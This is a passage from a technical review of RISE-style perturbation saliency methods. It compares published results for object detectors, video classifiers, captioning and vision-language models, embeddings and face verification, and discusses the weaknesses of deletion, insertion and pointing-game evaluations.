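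On two small industrial datasets, D-MFPP had a better D-Deletion score than D-RISE with 500 masks but a worse one with 10,000. Andres and Del Ser's larger test covers all of YOLOv8's confident detections in 5,000 COCO images. It includes their own method, D-CRISP, which in this test uses one quarter random grid masks and three quarters superpixel masks.

| Method | Masks | D-Deletion (lower is better) | D-Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
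|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.228 | 0.831 | 91.1% |
| D-RISE | 500 | 0.255 | 0.802 | 73.6% |
| D-CLOSE | 5,000 | 0.139 | 0.856 | 97.4% |
| D-CLOSE | 500 | 0.146 | 0.853 | 96.1% |
| D-MFPP | 5,000 | 0.118 | 0.858 | 98.4% |
| D-MFPP | 500 | 0.137 | 0.853 | 96.8% |
| D-CRISP | 5,000 | 0.119 | 0.859 | 97.4% |
| D-CRISP | 500 | 0.139 | 0.850 | 91.5% |

All three superpixel methods did better with 500 masks than D-RISE did with 5,000. This is much stronger evidence for superpixels than the classifier results, where they brought little or no gain at equal numbers of masks. Detectors may benefit more because a single picture often contains objects of very different sizes, and these methods cover several scales at once. None of these studies tested square grids at several scales, so the shape of the cells may matter less than the range of sizes.

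The gap also depends on how the results are averaged. People make up about 30% of the detections. When every class counts equally, D-RISE's D-Deletion score is 0.101 and D-MFPP's is 0.075. Much of D-RISE's deficit therefore comes from a few common classes.

Superpixel masks have to be made for each picture, but one set of grid masks works for any number of pictures. Andres and Del Ser took about 78 seconds to make 5,000 grid masks.

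### When only the boxes are available

Some detectors return nothing but coordinates. Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data*, developed BODEM for this case, mainly to test software that recognises buttons and menus on a screen. It works from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the picture into blocks of 128 by 128 pixels.
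2. Hide one block and a random half of its neighbours, run the detector and find the box closest to the original one.
3. Give each hidden block an importance of 1 minus the IoU of the two boxes, and average this over all the masks that hid the block.
4. Halve the width of the blocks and repeat, choosing mainly blocks that were important in the previous round, until they are 4 pixels wide.

Moradi and colleagues tested BODEM on screen controls, aircraft and road vehicles, with a different detector for each. On screen controls, BODEM had a deletion score of 0.058, against 0.113 for D-RISE, and an insertion score of 0.875, against 0.612. The other two tests gave similar results. BODEM's maps also differed between repeated runs by only about a third as much as D-RISE's. However, both scores measured only box overlap, which is what BODEM uses to build its maps, whereas D-RISE's maps also reflect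 class and objectness.

Like the adaptive methods described earlier, BODEM risks making early mistakes permanent, because a block that gets zero in a coarse round stays at zero in the finer ones. Moradi and colleagues list as limitations the amount of computation required, the small size of the aircraft test (83 images), and the lack of a user study.

### Faster maps from gradients

Gradient-based methods are much faster for users who have access to the network. G-CAME builds on Grad-CAM, which on its own highlights every object of a class. To single out one object, G-CAME uses the gradient of that object's class score to locate it in the network's activation maps. It then multiplies each map by a bell-shaped window centred on that location, which suppresses activations far from the object.

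Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.435 seconds per object for G-CAME and 252 seconds for D-RISE with YOLOX. G-CAME's speed advantage is smaller for images with many objects, because D-RISE can use the same detector runs to explain all of them. For 20 objects, G-CAME would need about 9 seconds and D-RISE still about 252. G-CAME also had higher pointing-game accuracy, 98% against 86%.

The window makes that last result hard to interpret. A map that has to be centred on the object will do well in a test of whether its peak is on the object, even if the detector relied on something else. G-CAME would also tend to fade out the tap above the sink or a planted dot far from the hydrant. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the fifth of the pixels marked most important in each map and reran the detector, its confidence fell by 42.3% with D-RISE's maps and by 36.8% with G-CAME's, so D-RISE was better at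 finding pixels that mattered to the detector.

Gradients also work less well for newer detectors that combine pictures with text. For Grounding DINO's correct detections in COCO, Chen and colleagues found the following:

| Method | Access needed | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Internals | 0.153 | 0.244 | 17.5% |
| ODAM | Internals | 0.052 | 0.310 | 54.3% |
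| D-HSIC | Outputs | 0.044 | 0.378 | 73.3% |
| D-RISE | Outputs | 0.040 | 0.441 | 95.0% |
| Visual Precision Search | Outputs | 0.038 | 0.546 | 98.9% |

ODAM is a version of Grad-CAM for detectors. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does poorly here because both the text and the picture influence the gradients. D-HSIC applies the HSIC method from the section on cheaper sampling to detectors. HSIC had better deletion scores than RISE on classifiers, but it did not keep this advantage on detectors.

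Visual Precision Search, their own method, divides the picture into 100 superpixels and builds up a set of visible regions one at a time. At each step it adds the region that does most to make the detector find the object when only the set is visible and miss it when only the set is hidden. These two goals are close to what insertion and deletion measure, so the method has an advantage in those tests. It led to a correct detection for 70% of misclassified objects, compared with 50% for D-RISE.

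With 100 regions, the search has to try 5,050 candidate sets, each with two runs of the detector, or about 10,100 runs per object. Each object needs its own search, so ten objects take about 101,000 runs, while D-RISE needs 5,000 for all of them. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) instead search all the objects at the same time, looking for a part of each that is enough for the detection, such as the top of an apple. They report that their algorithm adds negligible time to a run of YOLO.

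### Choosing a method in 2026

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, counted Google Scholar results that mention both explainable AI and object detection. The number rose from about 89 a month in 2022 to 376 a month in early 2025. They still describe research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with work on classifiers.

The published scores can't be combined into one ranking, because the studies use different detectors and define deletion differently. On COCO alone, D-RISE's deletion score ranges from 0.040 to 0.228. None of the comparisons above includes all four of D-MFPP, BODEM, G-CAME and Visual Precision Search.

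For a detector that can only be queried, the COCO results support using D-MFPP or D-CRISP instead of plain D-RISE, particularly when there is time for only a few hundred masks. Both are still based on D-RISE's similarity score. Visual Precision Search is worth the computation for explaining a single important error. Gradient methods suit large numbers of pictures if the network's internals are accessible and the question is not about the object's surroundings.

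## Video, captions and other kinds of input and output

To use RISE on a new kind of model, you have to decide how to hide parts of the input and which single number to read from the output. Hiding is usually the easier part. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that reason in words about pictures, blurs parts of the picture and replaces words of the question with a padding token, which is meaningless filler. According to *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025), the software package DIANNA has masks for text, tables and time series.

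The score is harder to choose. An image classifier outputs a probability, but a captioning model outputs a sentence, and a face-verification system compares two photographs.

### Masks that extend through time

A video classifier takes a stack of frames and names the action in it, such as "playing flute". The probability of that action can serve as the score, so only the masks need to change. The mask grid gains a time dimension, and each cell covers one patch of the picture for a stretch of time. A 7 by 7 grid with four time steps has 196 cells, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions gives 1,568.

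Finer grids also need more masks. Suppose the score is additive and each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is split into four equal stretches of time. Each new cell then contributes a quarter as much as the old one. By the earlier planning formula, a map with the count correction needs four times as many masks to show each new cell's contribution as clearly. A plain RISE map can need up to 16 times as many, because the noise from the average score doesn't shrink with the cells.

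Enlarging the grid along time also blurs brief events. If a clip has 80 frames and the grid has four time steps, the original recipe stretches the grid over 100 frames, so each cell covers 25 frames. If the only frame that matters is one in the middle of the clip, where a bat hits a ball, the map would rise gradually from the first frame to the middle and then fall until the last. Two such events less than about 33 frames apart would merge into a single peak.

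Shorter cells would sharpen the map but hide less. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network often doesn't need a patch that is hidden in only two or three of them.

### Video RISE compared with regression

In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) adapted six explanation methods to video, including RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP. They used these methods to explain the predictions of TimeSformer, a transformer that takes 8 frames of a clip, and of TANet and TPN, two convolutional networks that take 80. They drew 30 videos that all three networks had classified correctly from each of three datasets. Kinetics 400 and UCF101 are collections of YouTube videos, and ETRI-Activity3D contains fixed-camera recordings of people's daily activities at home.

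Video RISE used a grid of 4 by 7 by 7 cells and 1,000 masks. Each cell was visible in about 500 masks, compared with 2,000 or 4,000 in the original settings for photographs. Video LIME and Video Kernel SHAP also used 1,000 masks but hid about 200 superpixels that could span several frames. All three methods filled the hidden regions with a blurred copy of the video. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had found that a solid colour such as black disturbed the networks too much, whichever region it covered.

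These are the averages over the three networks:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.171 | 0.781 | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| Video Kernel SHAP | 0.225 | 0.716 | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Video RISE | 0.208 | 0.720 | 3.3% | 35.6% |

Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on every network. Some of its lead over Video RISE probably comes from regression, which removes the noise that other cells add to each average, and some may come from the superpixels. But Kernel SHAP also fits a regression to superpixels, and it did no better than RISE overall. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that too many of Kernel SHAP's masks hid more than half of the video. They suggest fitting LIME's linear model to RISE's masks, which would show how much regression contributes by itself.

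Video RISE was far ahead only on average drop. To measure this, the tester blurs the video, most strongly where the map's values are lowest, then runs the network once and records how much confidence it loses. Gaya-Morey and colleagues doubt that Video RISE's result reflects better explanations, because the test may favour maps that leave more of the video intact. They call such maps "sparse", but their argument only works for maps with widespread high values. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the video unchanged and get a perfect 0%.

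The way they prepared the maps may have widened the gap. They set all negative values to zero, so the test completely blurs those regions in the LIME and Kernel SHAP maps. Raw RISE maps have no negative values, so they are not affected.

The pointing game covers only the 30 videos from UCF101, the one collection with labelled boxes. Over the three networks, Video RISE had 32 hits out of 90 and Video LIME had 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes mark people, so a reasonable explanation can count as a miss if it highlights something else. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods gave the highest values to the wicket, which was outside the box and so counted as a miss.

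### Objects that move

Kikuchi and colleagues extended BOREx, their method for refining an existing map, to video. They started from RISE maps of clips from Kinetics 400 and used masks that hide a square at the same position for a set number of frames. BOREx improved the deletion score and the overlap with labelled objects, but there was no evidence that it improved the insertion score (p = 0.90). On photographs, it had improved insertion but not deletion. The refined maps tended to highlight a moving object in only part of the clip because, as Kikuchi and colleagues explain, a fixed square can't hide the object in every frame.

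AOSA, a method from 2023, instead moves the patch with the motion in the video, which it estimates using optical flow (how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next). Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared the version that moves a single patch with a block that stays in place for part of the clip. The fixed block had the better deletion score (0.34 against 0.41) and more hits in the pointing game (40% against 29%). Both scored 0.60 on insertion, and the moving patch had the better average drop.

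They point out that optical flow fails at camera cuts and has trouble with objects that enter after the first frame. A patch that follows an object through the whole clip also gives every frame the same importance, so the map can't show which moment was decisive. Neither method in this comparison hides random combinations of regions, so it is still unclear whether RISE would benefit from masks that follow the motion.

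### The next word of a caption

Petsiuk and colleagues already applied RISE to a captioning model in 2018. Such a model writes a sentence one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. That probability is the score:

f(I, s, w) = P(w | I, s)

Here I is the image, s is the sentence so far and w is the word to explain. RISE masks the image and leaves the sentence unchanged. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", Petsiuk and colleagues made one map for "horse", given the opening "A", and another for "carriage", given "A horse and". The word doesn't have to be in the caption; they also made a map for "white" as the first word. They show these maps as examples and don't measure their quality.

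The preceding text alone can make a word likely. Suppose the model gives "carriage" a probability of 0.6 after "A horse and" with the whole picture hidden, and 0.9 with all of it visible. Only 0.3 depends on the picture, and the 0.6 becomes part of the map's offset, which min–max scaling hides.

### Scoring a longer answer

Vision-language models take a picture and a text and write an answer in tokens (words or parts of words) that may run to several paragraphs. One way to get a single number is to measure how probable the original answer remains when part of the picture is hidden.

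EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced, adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the user wants to explain:

score = Σ P(tokenᵢ | visible regions, prompt, earlier tokens)

The earlier tokens always come from the original answer, because if the model wrote a new answer for each mask, the new tokens would no longer correspond to the original ones.

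*DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about documents, uses perplexity instead. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text likely, and for an answer of N tokens it is

ρ = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

A region's importance is log ρ with the region masked minus log ρ for the whole page, which equals the average fall in log probability per token. Taking logarithms can change which regions look important, because a fall in a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 1%, although the first hardly affects a sum of probabilities.

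Tokens that follow from grammar or from the question dilute the picture's effect on either score. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on visual questions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. EAGLE's deletion score was 0.70 for whole answers but 0.37 for the tokens they class as sensitive. A user who wants to know which part of the picture led the model to output "cat" should therefore score that token rather than the whole sentence.

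When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already state the answer, which makes the visual evidence harder to find by masking. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps the generated reasoning fixed while it hides parts of the picture, and *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) also rescores the original text. If the reasoning includes "the sign reads 40", the answer "40" will stay probable even when a mask hides the sign. To find the visual evidence, the user would have to score the first mention of the number.

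These scores would work with random masks, but neither EAGLE nor DocAttriBench uses random masks. EAGLE adds superpixels to a set one at a time, which took 4 to 13 minutes per caption. DocAttriBench masks one candidate region at a time, so, like occlusion, it can miss redundant evidence, such as a total that appears twice on an invoice.

### When only the text is available

Some services return an answer without any probabilities. PixelSHAP, from Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, does use random combinations in this case, though of whole objects instead of grid cells. It finds the objects in the picture with a detector, hides each one in turn and then hides random combinations. The model writes a new answer each time. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning,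 and the score is

v(S) = cos(E(y), E(y_S))

where y is the original answer, y_S is the answer when only the objects in S are visible, and E gives the embedding. PixelSHAP uses these scores to estimate a Shapley value for each object.

Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on photographs from COCO with questions that each required attention to one object. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 61% of cases for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both commercial models. Always choosing the object nearest the centre of the image gave 37%. GPT-4o had written the questions and named the target objects, so the test measures whether PixelSHAP finds the object a question is about, which may differ from what the model used to answer it.

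Gemini's accuracy also depended on how the objects were hidden. The 67% came from boxes that left neighbouring objects visible. Accuracy was 58% when the mask covered the whole box, which can hide neighbouring objects too, and 60% when it followed the object's outline, which leaves a recognisable silhouette.

Similarity between answers is a cruder score than probability. It falls when the model merely rewords its answer, and it may hardly change when "the light is red" becomes "the light is green". Any variation in the model's wording from run to run adds noise that only more masks can average out.

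*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids long answers by asking yes-or-no questions. It needs only 16 runs per map, far fewer than RISE. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The score is

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw outputs for the two answers. Each cell of the map gets the score of its row times the score of its column. The study includes maps for GPT-6 Sol, made through the company's interface.

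In a test with Qwen3-VL-4B, *AnswerMap* greyed out the eighth of each picture with the highest saliency values, which changed 53% of the model's correct answers to questions about text in photographs. Using occlusion maps, which took 65 runs, changed 49%, and greying out random regions changed 8%. The study did not run RISE, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the method that needs less computation.

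Multiplying rows by columns works best for a single object. If there is a dog in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the map will have equally high values in all four corners. The strips also show where the model can recognise something in isolation, but its original answer may not have depended on those areas.

### Scores based on embeddings

Some networks are trained without labels and output only an embedding of the image, so there is no class to explain. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, compare the image with masked copies of itself:

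R(λ) = E[ cos(h, h_M) · M(λ) ]

Here h is the embedding of the whole image and h_M is the embedding of the masked image. A pixel gets a high value if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when the pixel is visible. On a ResNet50 trained with labels, RELAX scored 72.6% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, and the best gradient method scored 67.1%. Because the map isn't for any particular class, a hit on any labelled object counted.

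Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error at a pixel below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula, N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²), where N is the number of masks, t the error and δ the chance of exceeding it, requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees an error below 0.03 with the same probability. The actual error may be much smaller, because their program applies the count correction.

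Face verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In CorrRISE, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, mask one photograph, leave the other intact and record the cosine similarity s of the two embeddings. A pixel's value is the correlation between its mask value and the similarity over all masks:

S(λ) = corr(M(λ), s)

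Regions with positive values raise the system's similarity score for the two faces, and regions with negative values lower it. The method then masks the second photograph in the same way. Masking both at once would interfere with the result, because the system may match two masked faces even if they belong to different people.

For masks of zeros and ones, the correlation is a rescaled difference map. The covariance of mask value and score is p(1 − p) · D, as in the derivation for LIME, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

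S(λ) = √(p(1 − p)) · D(λ) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. As with Sobol indices, the division removes the overall size of the effects.

On a standard collection of faces, CorrRISE outperformed an earlier adaptation of RISE, with a deletion score of 23.3% against 34.4% and an insertion score of 85.7% against 81.8%. Both scores measure the system's accuracy over the whole collection as pixels are removed or restored. Given enough of the same zero-one masks, RISE would rank the pixels in the same order as CorrRISE, so the advantage probably comes from CorrRISE's different masks, which contain ten small patches each, and from the lower noise of a correlation. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) applies CorrRISE unchanged to face identification, where a system looks for a person in a collection of faces.

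The Distance Explainer of Meijer and Bos compares an image with any reference, including a caption. They used CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in a common space, and measured the cosine distance between each masked image and the caption. At first they weighted the masks by distance, as RISE would, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights were nearly equal.

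The formulas for sampling error explain why this fails. If all the distances are close to 0.7, the coverage noise in a plain map from 1,000 masks is about 0.022, more than 200 times the differences that the map should show. Centring would remove most of this noise. Meijer and Bos instead rank the masks by distance and keep only the two extremes:

map(λ) = Σ M(λ) over the nearest 10% − Σ M(λ) over the farthest 10%

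Both groups contain the same number of masks, so the offset cancels.

In one example, Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". With a keep probability of 0.1 or less, the map highlighted the wheels, which the model may take for parts of a bicycle when little else is visible. At 0.2 or more, it highlighted the body of the car. They recommend trying a range of keep probabilities for each image.

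## Whether the maps are right: tests and objections

In the car example, two keep probabilities produced two different explanations of the same comparison, and the maps alone do not show which is closer to what the model relies on. Finding out requires tests, but the tests for saliency maps also have weaknesses.

### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet's validation images, explaining the network's top-ranked class for each image. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

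| Method | Model runs per map | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but it also used the most runs. Its deletion score on VGG16 was only 0.003 better than LIME's. In Sakowicz's tests, going from 1,000 to 4,000 masks improved RISE's deletion score by about twice that much, so the extra runs could explain this gap. They are harder to credit for RISE's lead over LIME on ResNet50 (0.014) and for both insertion results.

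RISE had mixed results in the pointing game. Its strongest competitors were CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that works only on certain architectures, and c-MWP, the contrastive version of excitation backprop.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | – | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| c-MWP | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |

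RISE led on VGG16, by seven points on VOC and by one on COCO. On ResNet50 it came third on both datasets.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) also found no method that led on all five kinds of measure it used, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. The Sobol and HSIC methods have since beaten RISE on deletion but not on insertion.

### Does the deletion test just repeat RISE?

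RISE and the deletion test both blank out parts of a picture and record the model's score. In the 2018 experiments, they also used the same fill value. A good deletion score for RISE might therefore reflect only the similarity between the two procedures, not the accuracy of the map.

Even though RISE and the deletion test both use zero fill, an exact RISE map can score worse on the test than another map. RISE averages over pictures with about half the cells hidden, while the deletion test follows one path from the complete picture to the blank one. In the earlier "farm" example, the score is 0.9 if any of ten sheep is visible, plus 0.05 if a gate is visible. With p = 0.5 and unlimited masks, RISE ranks the gate first. If all eleven patches are the same size, deleting the gate and then the sheep gives an average score of 0.86 over the eleven removals. Deleting the sheep first gives a better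 (lower) average of 0.83.

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* compared a RISE map made with zero fill to a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a flamingo. RISE lost the deletion test when the test also used zero fill, but won when the test filled removed pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph. Grad-CAM won when the test used the blurred copy but removed the least important pixels first. The example shows that using the same fill for the map and the test does not always help RISE, though one picture cannot show how often this happens.

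The objection still has some force. If a network responds to the outline of a blanked-out patch, RISE will count that response as evidence. This will improve the map's result on the deletion test, whose pictures contain similar patches. The deletion test can therefore detect a noisy or misplaced map, but not an error caused by blanking. The insertion test is a partial check because it starts from a blurred picture, and RISE's lead in 2018 was clearest on that test.

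Both scores also ignore the size of the values in a map. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) still uses both scores but adds Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which compares the share of a map's total value restored so far with the share of the model's response recovered. Raw RISE maps would score badly on this test because their offset can put most of the map's total value on irrelevant pixels.

### Planted clues, known answers and human judges

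The small D-RISE test with dots planted beside fire hydrants is still the best evidence for the RISE family that doesn't depend on a model's response to blanked-out pictures.

Synthetic pictures allow a more systematic test. *FunnyBirds* (2023) provides artificial birds for which the smallest set of important parts is known, so a tester can count how many of those parts a map highlights. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM highlighted only some of the important parts.

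Human studies have mostly measured preference. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 39 adults to compare RISE with RISE+, their variant that gives less weight to unnatural-looking masked images. For each of ten photographs, participants saw both maps and answered ten questions, such as which explanation was more reliable. They preferred RISE+ by large margins on all five qualities the questions covered, including trust and understanding.

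But the participants had no way of knowing what the classifier had used. They would probably have voted for a map that covered the object even if the classifier had relied on the background. The researchers also chose the ten photographs from those where the two maps visibly differed, so the result doesn't show how often the choice of method matters.

### Masked pictures are unlike the training data

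Most image classifiers are trained on whole photographs. A photograph with half its area blanked out is unlike anything in their training data, and classifiers' scores for unfamiliar inputs can be badly wrong. Qiu and colleagues cite a classifier of handwritten digits that classified an image of pure noise with 91% confidence. If the scores for masked images are unreliable, a map built from them is unreliable too, however many masks it uses.

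The same problem affects the deletion test. To demonstrate this, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a map of random noise in a comparison of explanation methods. It concludes that the score falls both because the picture loses information and because the remaining pixels become isolated from one another. A map that scatters its high values can therefore get a good deletion score by breaking the picture up. RISE's large cells and soft edges reduce this effect, both in its masks and in the order its maps set for removing pixels.

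*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) ranked 23 methods using a deletion score designed to keep the altered pictures within the range of the training data. In this test, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, could beat methods that hide parts of the input. RISE's whole family may therefore rank differently depending on whether the test uses pictures unlike the training data. The study also found that the sign of the values matters more than previously assumed, which is a reason to use the difference map instead of raw RISE values.

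### RISE+ and its inlier scores

RISE+ multiplies the weight of each mask by an inlier score s, which estimates how much the masked picture resembles the training data:

S⁺(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) · sₙ · Mₙ(λ)

A second network calculates the inlier score by comparing the features of the masked picture with those typical of each class and taking the closest match. The method then rescales the result so that the original photograph gets 1 and a completely grey picture gets 0. The second network needs training data like the classifier's. Training it on four graphics cards took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet.

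Qiu and colleagues tested RISE+ on groups of 500 photographs. They used the ordinary deletion score and their own version, Deletion+, which multiplies the classifier's score at each step by the inlier score.

| Data and classifier | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE+ | Deletion+, RISE | Deletion+, RISE+ | Pointing game, RISE | Pointing game, RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 95.8% | 97.0% |
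| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 95.3% | 94.0% |

On ImageNet, RISE+ barely changed the ordinary deletion score. On VOC, it made the score 13% worse for ResNet50 and 29% worse for VGG16. The Deletion+ score improved in all four cases. Qiu and colleagues consider Deletion+ the fairer test because ordinary deletion relies on unfamiliar pictures. But RISE+ builds its maps with the same inlier scores that Deletion+ uses, so testing RISE+ with Deletion+ is more open to the charge of circularity than testing RISE with ordinary deletion.

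The largest gains came in cases of "degradation", which made up 7.4% of the total. In these, the RISE map is nearly the same whatever the picture shows, because it is little more than the average of all the masks. This happens when the classifier's score hardly changes from mask to mask, for instance when the object fills the picture. In the degraded cases on VOC with ResNet50, RISE+ raised pointing-game accuracy from 53% to 93%.

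That improvement is less informative than it looks. If the classifier's score is 0.99 for every mask, then S⁺ is 0.99 times a sum of masks weighted only by their inlier scores. The map then shows which parts of the picture lead the second network to rate it as typical, and contains no information about the classifier. Its peak may well fall on the object, and the pointing game would count that as a hit. Centring the scores also removes the average-mask pattern, without a second network. If nothing stands out above the noise after that, these masks cannot explain this prediction.

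### Changing the fill value

A simpler way to look for mask artefacts is to remake the map with a different fill. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* tried black, grey, white, the colour that preprocessing turns into zero, and a strongly blurred copy of the photograph. Weaker blurs from earlier work could leave the classifier's probability for the correct class well above zero, so they did not hide the evidence.

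The study used 16,384 masks per map and kept only pictures whose maps agreed between runs, so sampling noise should not explain the differences between fills. In one example, changing the fill changed how many of the people in the photograph the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with a second. These are selected examples, and the study doesn't measure how often a map's main peak moves.

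The study also reports that only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave stable maps, even with 32,768 masks. It ran RISE three times on each photograph and counted the maps as stable if the distance between them stayed below a limit. That limit was the most common distance in the sample, so many photographs were bound to exceed it, and the count of 389 is a poor guide to how many maps were too noisy to use. The study's detailed example of failure is a photograph of several goldfish, which is the familiar case of redundant evidence, and lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 made the maps agree.

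The study concludes that people shouldn't use such methods in practice. Its examples support the narrower rule of distrusting any feature of a map that disappears when the fill changes.

Some fills also hide less than others. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with any single colour. It hid even less as the superpixels got smaller, because a mosaic of small average colours is a coarse copy of the photograph. In the superpixel versions of RISE, a fill that hides little produces a faint map.

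### Switching off activations instead of pixels

If every fill adds something to the picture, one way out is not to fill at all. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, leave the input alone and switch off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden region. Their program for convolutional networks, ConvAD, works as follows:

1. Run the picture through a layer and pass the mask through a matching operation, to track which activations depend on hidden pixels.
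2. Set an activation to zero if all the input it covers is hidden.
3. Repeat this before later layers can mix the hidden region's activations with the rest.

They prove that the network's output stays the same when the mask hides nothing.

The ConvAD experiments used three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets to search for small sets of pixels that are enough to keep the original label. Ordinary fills could give absurd results. For a photograph of an ibex, every ordinary fill shown led to a set of pixels that the network classified as "ibex" although it contained no part of the animal. The set found with ConvAD overlapped with the ibex.

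Chanchal and colleagues then pasted each set of pixels onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the label stayed the same. ConvAD's sets were 30–40% more robust on average than those from other methods, and up to 22% more likely to work on a different network. Their size may explain part of this, because a larger piece of the original photograph is more likely to keep its label. On ImageNet with ResNet50, sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence covered 24% of the picture with ConvAD and 11% with zero fill.

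The most important result for users of RISE is that different fills agreed more with one another than with ConvAD. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets from different fills overlapped by 0.56 to 0.78, but their overlap with ConvAD's sets never exceeded 0.47. Different fills can evidently share an error, so a map that stays much the same when the fill changes may still contain artefacts.

The experiments used other explanation methods, not RISE. RISE could use ConvAD's scores instead of the scores for blanked-out pictures, but the user would then need access to the network's internals, which removes the main advantage of a black-box method. ConvAD works only on convolutional networks so far. The hidden region also still has some influence where a filter covers both hidden and visible pixels, and large areas of zeros may be as different from what later layers received in training as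 a grey patch is from what the first layer received.

### An industrial audit with opposite results

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested RISE on two kinds of factory image. The first was the wafer map, a small diagram of a silicon wafer that marks each chip as working or defective. Networks trained on these maps classify the pattern of defects, such as a ring or a scratch.

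The audit compared four networks, using Grad-CAM as the model-specific method for three and Attention Rollout for the fourth, ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout multiplies the network's attention weights layer by layer to trace which patches influence the output. The audit's hypothesis was that a method is more faithful if it reads values the network uses to reach a decision. RISE served as the control, with 4,000 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and p = 0.5. The table gives deletion scores for 198 wafer maps, including scores for removing pixels in random order.

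| Network | Model-specific method, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Model-specific method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

RISE beat every model-specific method by a wide margin. It also had higher insertion scores, between 0.82 and 0.86, while the best model-specific method reached 0.69. The four networks scored almost the same with RISE, so the large differences in the first column come from the explanation methods, not the networks. Attention Rollout did best among the model-specific methods, as the hypothesis predicts, but it still did worse than RISE, even though it reads the network's internal values and RISE only queries the network from outside.

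RISE's lead is partly due to weak competing methods. Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on all three networks. On ResNet18+CBAM it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. Filling with zero also suits wafer maps unusually well, because zero is their background value. A blanked-out chip looks like a place with no chip, so a masked wafer map is much closer to a normal input than a photograph with a grey hole is.

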